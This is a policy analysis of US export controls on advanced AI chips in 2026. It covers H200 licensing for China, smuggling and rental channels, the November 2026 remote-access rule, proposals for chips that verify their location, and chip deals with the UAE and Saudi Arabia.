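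China had by then built a licensing system much like the American one. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, the first significant deliveries to the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

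Beijing directed companies to put most of their other H200s in Hong Kong, where data centers don't have enough power for them. Nvidia's stock for Chinese customers, then about 500,000 chips, would need around 625 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centers together have about 581. By November, roughly 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

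On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data that the government normally keeps secret. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported that BIS had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as linked to China's military, and the committee cited this as a reason for concern. Nvidia replied that the licenses had strict conditions and limited volumes.

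Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* noted that the documents still marked several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped". The available figures for each stage are far apart:

| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sought licenses, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | House committee data |
| BIS approved, same period | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD | House committee data |
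| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | CNA |
| Nvidia sold, quarter to October 25, 2026 | About 90,000, if all were H200s at $27,000 each | Calculated from $2.4 billion in sales |
| Reached the mainland with Beijing's approval | About 10,000 each for several companies | CNA |

The sales figure is rough because Nvidia reported $2.4 billion for all its licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, without giving a separate figure for the H200. It still suggests that Chinese companies bought around a tenth as many chips as Washington had approved. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

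### What the two episodes say about the case for selling

Chinese companies wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight of them, three times the price a year earlier. According to a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder told investors in May that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. These are signs that Chinese companies find it hard to do without American chips, though Brookings argued that they can manage.

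Beijing was willing to make its companies bear that expense, which weakens both the Huawei argument and the leverage argument. According to a July report in The Information, a technology publication, officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. Under such a policy, companies use American chips for the work that Huawei's can't yet do well, and Huawei keeps the rest of the market. Phillips-Robins had predicted this in December 2025.

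The evidence better supports the argument about software. Chinese labs still want Nvidia chips for training, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow. At list prices, those orders are worth over $35 billion, more than Nvidia's stock of unsold H200s. If the cards arrive, many Chinese engineers will keep working in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, even without H200s.

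Supporters of selling can fairly object that 2026 was a poor test, because Beijing was reacting to three years of restrictions and one sudden ban. ITIF had also recommended that Washington demand access to the Chinese market in trade talks, but Washington apparently didn't press very hard. After Trump met Xi Jinping in May, the US trade representative said chip controls had not been a major topic. But that history will affect any future test too, and a new offer will come from a US government that has already changed its mind several times.

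### What a million H200s would add

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so a million of them would add about 1 million H100 equivalents to China's computing power. How much that matters depends on how much China already has. ChinaTalk counted chips by source and estimated 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A million more would be a 36% increase, or 21% to 56% across the range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. That implies a total of about 2 million, which a million more would increase by about half. The Institute for Progress's more recent estimate is 4.6 million, which would make the increase 22%.

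The same formula that gives the American lead in time also gives the effect of these sales:

months lost = 12 × log(new stock ÷ old stock) ÷ log g

With usable compute growing 13-fold a year (g = 13), the results are:

| H200s delivered | Increase from 2.8 million | Increase from 4.6 million | American lead shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 3% | 2% | About 0.1 months |
| 1 million | 36% | 22% | 0.9 to 1.4 months |
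| 3 million | 107% | 65% | 2.3 to 3.4 months |

Sales on the scale of 2026 therefore made almost no difference, while several million chips would erase much of a seven-month lead. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would use the new chips much as they use their existing ones. If they used all the new chips for training, where their own chips are weakest, the effect on their best models could be larger. A cluster of 10,000 H200s is enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, though leading American labs now use more than 100,000 chips at a time.

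Some H200s would also replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise smuggle or rent. Phillips-Robins thought many would if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands. Sales in the millions would far exceed the number of chips replaced this way.

Comparisons with China's yearly production are uncertain. IFP calculated in March 2026 that up to a million H200s would be about four times what China could make that year. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output alone at 880,000 H100 equivalents, which would make a million H200s only slightly more than a year of its production.

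A company with enough money can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so ITIF's point that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip matters less than it seems. IFP estimated in December 2025 that a training cluster built from H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from Blackwells. It also noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly Hopper chips.

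The United States would also have to wait longer for advanced chips if Nvidia had to make new H200s for China. Based on IFP's estimate of the production trade-off, making a million H200s would delay about 750,000 B200s, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Selling from existing stock avoids most of that delay.

### Matching Chinese chips and capping the number

Phillips-Robins and Tan, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a compromise. Phillips-Robins had advised President Biden's commerce secretary, but the proposal accepts the Trump administration's decision to sell. Washington would let American companies sell chips about as good as the best ones China can produce in quantity. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, and China wouldn't automatically get a better chip each time Nvidia improved its chips. The H200 would be too powerful to qualify at first.

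The United States would also limit the number of chips sold to China, to keep its own total computing power at perhaps eight or nine times China's. The current ratio is estimated at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

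Suppose the United States has 40 million H100 equivalents and China has 4 million. If Washington wants to keep a ratio of at least 8 to 1, China can have up to 5 million, so American companies can sell it 1 million. Under Moolenaar's version they can sell nothing, because the ratio is already exactly 10 to 1.

The main weakness is that nobody knows China's total well enough to apply the limit. In the example, the 8-to-1 limit would allow sales of 2 million if China has 3 million, but none if it has 5 million. ChinaTalk's range is much wider than 3 to 5 million. More than a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so officials would also have to decide whether to count it.

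Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledged that the ratio is hard to measure. Moolenaar wanted intelligence agencies to estimate it once a year, but the agencies have little experience with such commercial data. One wrong estimate could lead to a year of wrong decisions, and the chips sold would remain in China after the estimate was corrected. A government could allow for this by choosing a cautious ratio, but fewer chips would then be sold.

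Since the proposal appeared in April 2026, Beijing has admitted H200s mainly because they can do things that Chinese chips can't. A chip no better than Huawei's would compete with Huawei directly, and Beijing would have less reason to let it in. The proposal would protect the American lead in computing power, but American companies might sell few chips under it.

### Congress

Under current law the Commerce Department can approve chip sales without asking Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The January 2026 rule kept part of the idea by requiring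 exporters to show that they are not delaying American orders.

The H200 decision prompted a stronger bill. On December 19, 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025)). The committee approved it 42 to 2 a month later (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Democrats supported it after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales to China and other adversaries, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). In July, Senator Banks got a version into the Senate's defense bill for 2027 (WBIW's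 *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

A scandal at Nvidia then weakened the main opponent of such bills. In November 2026 Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of a Singapore data center company whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Huang told Congress that he had never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Nvidia has since signaled that it is open to some government limits on exports to adversaries (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

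On December 3 the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was necessary agreed to put three bills into the final defense package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland described the main provisions:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
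- **Chip Security Act:** The Commerce Department would have to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** The United States would negotiate with allies for tighter limits on chipmaking tools for China, then impose its own controls on foreign companies' products. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing existing machines, so companies could still do this work with American permission.

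The ban on Blackwells would make little immediate difference, because Trump already opposes selling them to China. But it would make denial more predictable by preventing him from offering them in a trade deal. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, which Phillips-Robins thought necessary for any attempt to win Huawei's customers. However, Nvidia has now stopped shipping the chips that were meant to win those customers.

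## How Chinese companies get restricted computing power, and the 2026 rule on renting it

Licensed H200s supply only a small part of the American computing power that Chinese companies use. Much more comes from smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access provided 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22%, according to Mint. That is about 1.1 million H100 equivalents rented and 1 million smuggled, out of the institute's total of 4.6 million.

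### Smuggling

Smugglers get AI servers into China by routing them through third countries and intermediary companies, Reuters explained. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced some chips through Southeast Asia and others through university purchases.

Estimates of chip smuggling have to allow for undetected shipments. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which suggest that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents of chips had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. There is no direct evidence for more than half of the chips in that median estimate. An earlier working paper from the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

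Customs records provide a separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if sellers hid the destination from Malaysian officials and buyers declared the servers to Chinese officials. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a port, so Epoch AI describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips.

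In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty. The announcement came on the same day as President Trump's H200 decision.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. These charges are still allegations. The technology included servers containing Nvidia chips, but the dollar total doesn't show how many chips reached China.

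### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Until November 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centers without a license, so Megaspeed's large purchases alone are not evidence of smuggling, and investigators have to establish where the chips went.

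Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025. In late November 2026 the US government put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, which essentially blocks further shipments to them. Blacklisting is an administrative decision that does not require a conviction, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and blamed "sources of leakages" in a vast supply chain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said the company had found no proof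 against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He said Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further, citing press reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up in data centers in Shanghai and that the Commerce Department had muzzled investigators (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither claim was confirmed at the hearing.

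It is also unclear how much Nvidia knew. Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", so Nvidia waited at least five months before cutting the company off. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the department told Nvidia, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

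A Chinese company can also try to buy chips through a subsidiary outside China, although this has required a license since late 2023. That requirement caused confusion because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into the same section as the worldwide licensing system that BIS then decided not to enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the question in May, and let bona fide data center operators keep using, until further notice, the chips they already had. It is hard to tell how much computing power Chinese companies gained through purchases by subsidiaries, because the Institute for Progress's reported totals don't count those purchases separately.

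Renting was easier because the Chinese company never received a chip. Alibaba and ByteDance have increasingly trained their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, on chips leased from non-Chinese operators, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The biggest hub is Malaysia, which has good relations with Beijing, a large Chinese-speaking population and a government that welcomes data centers. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centers in Malaysia and neighboring countries, and built much of this capacity for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

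The amount of computing power Chinese companies rent is even less certain than the number of smuggled chips, because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The higher figure is about twice the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the computing power China has, so it is useful only as an upper limit. The institute's figure for rentals is near the bottom of King's range.

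### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the new rule on renting. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use there. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

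12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculated that 223 of Nvidia's B300s would exceed it, as would four of the company's 72-chip racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a license. The new limit allows small rentals, but the largest training clusters have more than 100 times as many chips as it permits.

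BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several of them. Data centers are linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies would provide about 14.2 million TPP, so the rentals would require a license. Chinese companies would need about 1,450 unlinked data centers to rent 1.1 million H100 equivalents without exceeding the threshold at any of them, and they could not combine those chips to train one large model.

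Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

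The obligations continue after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers must warn buyers about it at the time of sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rental controls also apply to American companies' foreign data centers.

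Data centers that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will review applications case by case, but Southeast Asian operators expect licenses to be hard to get.

The rule exempts computing power rented for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer may not use the rented chips for anything else. The exemption could be hard to enforce because Alibaba and ByteDance run recommender systems but also develop leading AI models. Inspectors would have to check what the customer is computing as well as where the chips are.

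The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A separate license requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

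Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have the chips they design made abroad, as Huawei did when it ordered from TSMC through a shell company. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that a designer's advanced chip is exempt from the controls. This also affects designers in friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli companies that lack BIS approval.

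The new rental controls do not apply inside the United States. A chip in a Virginia data center has never left the country, so the rule does not restrict renting it to a Chinese company.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider did not ship or transmit anything to the user. It repeated this position in 2014, according to the Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2026 rule makes a large exception to that advice.

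WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questioned whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority to issue the remote access rule without a new law. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government.

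BIS can reply that it is still regulating hardware. American chips remain subject to US rules after export. BIS has long restricted goods based on their end use, and export regulations already treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. BIS therefore calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls.

That argument is strongest for chips a supplier has yet to ship and weakest for a data center that was already serving Chinese customers on November 19, since its chips stay in place and their use doesn't change. WilmerHale noted that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. If Congress passes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would also restrict remote use, BIS's authority over future rentals will be much clearer.

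### Whether earlier rentals were already illegal

BIS also claims that some rentals before November 2026 broke the law. Its October 2023 rule required a license for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now says this includes chips in a data center where such a company rents more than half the computing power. It has told violators that they should report themselves.

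The old and new tests apply to different data centers. In these examples, one Chinese company rents H100s abroad:

| Data center | Rented by the Chinese company | Old test, as BIS reads it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | License needed | Below |
| 1,000 H100s | 800 (12.6 million TPP) | License needed | Above |
| 100,000 H100s | 10,000 (158 million TPP) | No license needed | Above |

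Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". The words "for an entity" are broad enough to cover a main customer. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rentals, and BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not covered. A company that relied on that advice would have a reasonable defense.

A data center operator that applies for a license to continue its rentals has to tell BIS about them, which could expose it to penalties for past rentals. If it keeps renting without telling BIS, it risks fines, criminal charges or blacklisting.

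### What the rule could achieve

Rentals are the one channel through which Washington can take away computing power that Chinese companies already use. It cannot recall a smuggled chip, but an operator can end a customer's access in a day. If Chinese companies lost all their rented computing power and could not replace it, they would lose 24% of their total. By the lead-time formula, with usable compute growing 13-fold a year, this would lengthen the American lead by

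12 × log(1 ÷ 0.76) ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.3 months

The effect on China's best models could be larger, because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance train them on rented chips. It will be smaller if BIS grants many licenses, or if Chinese companies move exempt work abroad and use the chips this frees up at home for training.

American companies may rent some of the capacity that Chinese customers give up. That would help them only a little, because 1.1 million H100 equivalents is less than 5% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

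Some operators are already adjusting. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data center company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal it had announced four days earlier. Damac did not say why. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. Some operators had anticipated a rule like this and written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if US export controls changed.

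### How the rule could fail

BIS has very few people to enforce the rule abroad. In 2025 it had eight export control officers worldwide, including one in Singapore who covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since provided more money, and the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. It could reach 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the president's budget request. The new posts include ones in Malaysia and Thailand.

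In December 2025, an officer visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers and was shown dummy servers instead, according to an indictment. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. An officer who counts servers also cannot tell who is using them remotely. BIS will need customer records to find that out, but Chinese companies can try to hide behind intermediaries with unclear owners.

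Stricter rental rules could also increase smuggling. People in the industry told The Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint carried, that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and send their chips to China. If a fifth of the rented computing power moved this way, smuggled computing power would grow by about 220,000 H100 equivalents, or more than 20%. Washington would permanently lose control over the computing power that moved.

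American chipmakers could lose customers over time as well. Operators in the five countries now need a license unless they have an American parent, and all foreign operators have to reveal more about their clients. James Chai, a researcher at a Singapore institute, said only American companies could match the lost demand from Chinese clients. If American companies don't rent enough of the capacity, operators may have to cut their prices and will have less money for new Nvidia chips. Some may look to Chinese suppliers, although Huawei can't yet make enough chips even for its customers in China.

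BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tougher licensing and a lower status in the export control system. These threats may persuade governments to cooperate, but they also make non-American suppliers more attractive.

### Chips that report their location

A chip could help prove its location by answering a signal from a server in a known place. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that another computer could not easily answer for it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

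distance ≤ (round-trip time × speed of light) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

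The method works less well near borders, where it might not distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline. The missing replies would give BIS a reason to investigate, though they would not show where the chip had gone.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips are in. The software is optional for customers, so a smuggler won't install it. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that the company was introducing a technology called Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. He also described new senior compliance posts and a board committee on national security and export controls.

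The Chip Security Act would require a form of tracking. Nvidia has opposed legislation that would require location verification and reports of diversion. It has a commercial interest in avoiding the expense and a feature that could put off foreign buyers. But the concern about buyers is realistic, since Chinese regulators alleged that the H20 contained backdoors even without such a law.

Security is another objection. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers could exploit backdoors and remote kill switches in chips. A location check doesn't need the power to turn off a chip, so his argument is weaker against a version of the law that requires only location checks. Any mandatory system would still have to protect the chips' keys and the records of where customers keep their chips.

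Location checks would mostly help against smuggling. If a Beijing company rented a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia, so BIS would still have to find out who was using it.

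## Selling to the Gulf states: what each side gets

The US government sees China as a rival and wants to slow it down, but it wants to win over the Gulf states as partners. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have money and cheap energy, and they want AI industries of their own. Chips sold to them add to China's computing power only if Chinese companies end up owning or renting the chips.

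The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) distinguished three possible goals for American policy: control over advanced AI, promotion of American products, and leverage over other governments. It described the Gulf states as geopolitical swing states, where leverage matters most. It recommended that they get chips only if they stopped investing in China's AI and chip industries.

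### The exchange

The most visible American gain is investment. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion, and in May 2025 President Trump agreed to an economic partnership with Qatar that the White House valued at $1.2 trillion or more. Each figure is more than twice that country's annual economic output, so both are better read as long-term targets than as budgets.

The licenses for chip sales to the UAE require it to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar it spends on AI infrastructure at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The article's estimate that such terms would double the price of the chips for other countries overstates the expense, because the buyer owns what it invests in and loses money only if it could have earned more elsewhere. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce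 Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists energy, chip factories and critical minerals among the UAE's investments in the United States, as well as data centers.

Gulf money also supports American AI developers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in good relations with the Gulf, even though it favors denying chips to China.

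Washington also wants Gulf companies to remove Chinese equipment and Gulf governments to give it political support. When BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it cited the country's help in the American and Israeli war against Iran, which had begun in February.

In return, Gulf buyers get chips they cannot make and the chance to sell computing power to other countries. They also gain standing. Varghese reported in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that an Emirati minister described the July decision as recognition of his country's export controls.

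### How G42 took the American side

G42, an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi, made the clearest trade. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. The company had built its infrastructure with Chinese partners, including Huawei, and in 2022 it launched a $10 billion technology fund based in Shanghai.

In November 2023 The New York Times reported on American intelligence concerns about G42's links to China, and a senior US lawmaker later urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. G42 denied the report, but its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not work with both sides and would choose the American one (Confino, 2023, *'We cannot work with both sides'*).

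By February 2024 Xiao was saying that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence there, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). The holdings included an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance. Total Telecom reported that G42 also agreed to remove Huawei equipment, which American officials feared Chinese intelligence could use to gain access.

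Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, which the two companies drew up with both governments. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, welcomed the idea of working with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei", according to Fortune (2024).

G42 made its concessions before it got the chips. The second phase of its deal with Microsoft required American licenses to export AI hardware to the UAE on a large scale. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker the deal but never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. Carnegie noted that the delays frustrated both Microsoft and the Emiratis. Washington had shown that the prospect of chips could change a foreign company's behavior, but its slow licensing made the reward uncertain.

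### The Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced much of this bargaining with fixed limits. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) set out its three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, would have had almost unrestricted access.
- **Tier 2:** Most other countries, including the Gulf states, would have faced caps.
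- **Tier 3:** China and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, would have faced a presumption of denial.

The basic cap for a Tier 2 country for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by giving Washington certain assurances. BIS would have presumed approval for sales below the cap and refused sales above it. A company could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license and without counting toward the national cap.

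Companies that met strict security requirements could install more chips. One headquartered in a Tier 2 country could eventually have up to 320,000 H100s there. An approved American cloud company could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country and 25% in all of them together, and it had to keep at least half in the United States. If it had a million H100s, it could install up to 70,000 of them in the UAE.

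The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS would have presumptively denied licenses to export them to companies based outside Tier 1. A Gulf company could therefore have bought many chips and still been unable to get a copy of the best American models.

Carnegie thought the tiers were sound but criticized the details. It called the 7% limit unnecessary and wanted a clearer way for countries to earn a better tier. It also proposed cutting the license-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect the allowance for each.

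### From caps to individual deals

In May 2025, while Trump was visiting the Gulf, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE would receive about 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the new approach "compute diplomacy".

Chips could not be exported under the agreement until BIS licensed them, and BIS took six months to approve the first large purchases. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements.

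These numbers look smaller than the Diffusion Rule's caps because the chips are newer. A B300, the processor in a GB300, has a TPP of about 54,000. If each GB300 counts as one B300, the total for each company is

35,000 × 54,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 120,000 H100s

That is more than the doubled cap for a whole Tier 2 country, although the Diffusion Rule could have allowed more for a company that passed its security checks.

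In July 2026 BIS put the UAE in Country Group A:5, whose members get the broadest exemptions from licensing. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes.

Some Emirati buyers still need chip licenses despite the country's group membership. The July rule, as published in the Federal Register, exempts government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. It also exempts eight American companies (including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon) and two Emirati ones (G42 and its cloud division, Core42). MGX still needs licenses, though BIS said it intended to favorably review applications involving the fund.

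The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts first. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to BIS to keep it. The rule does not define an American company. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements.

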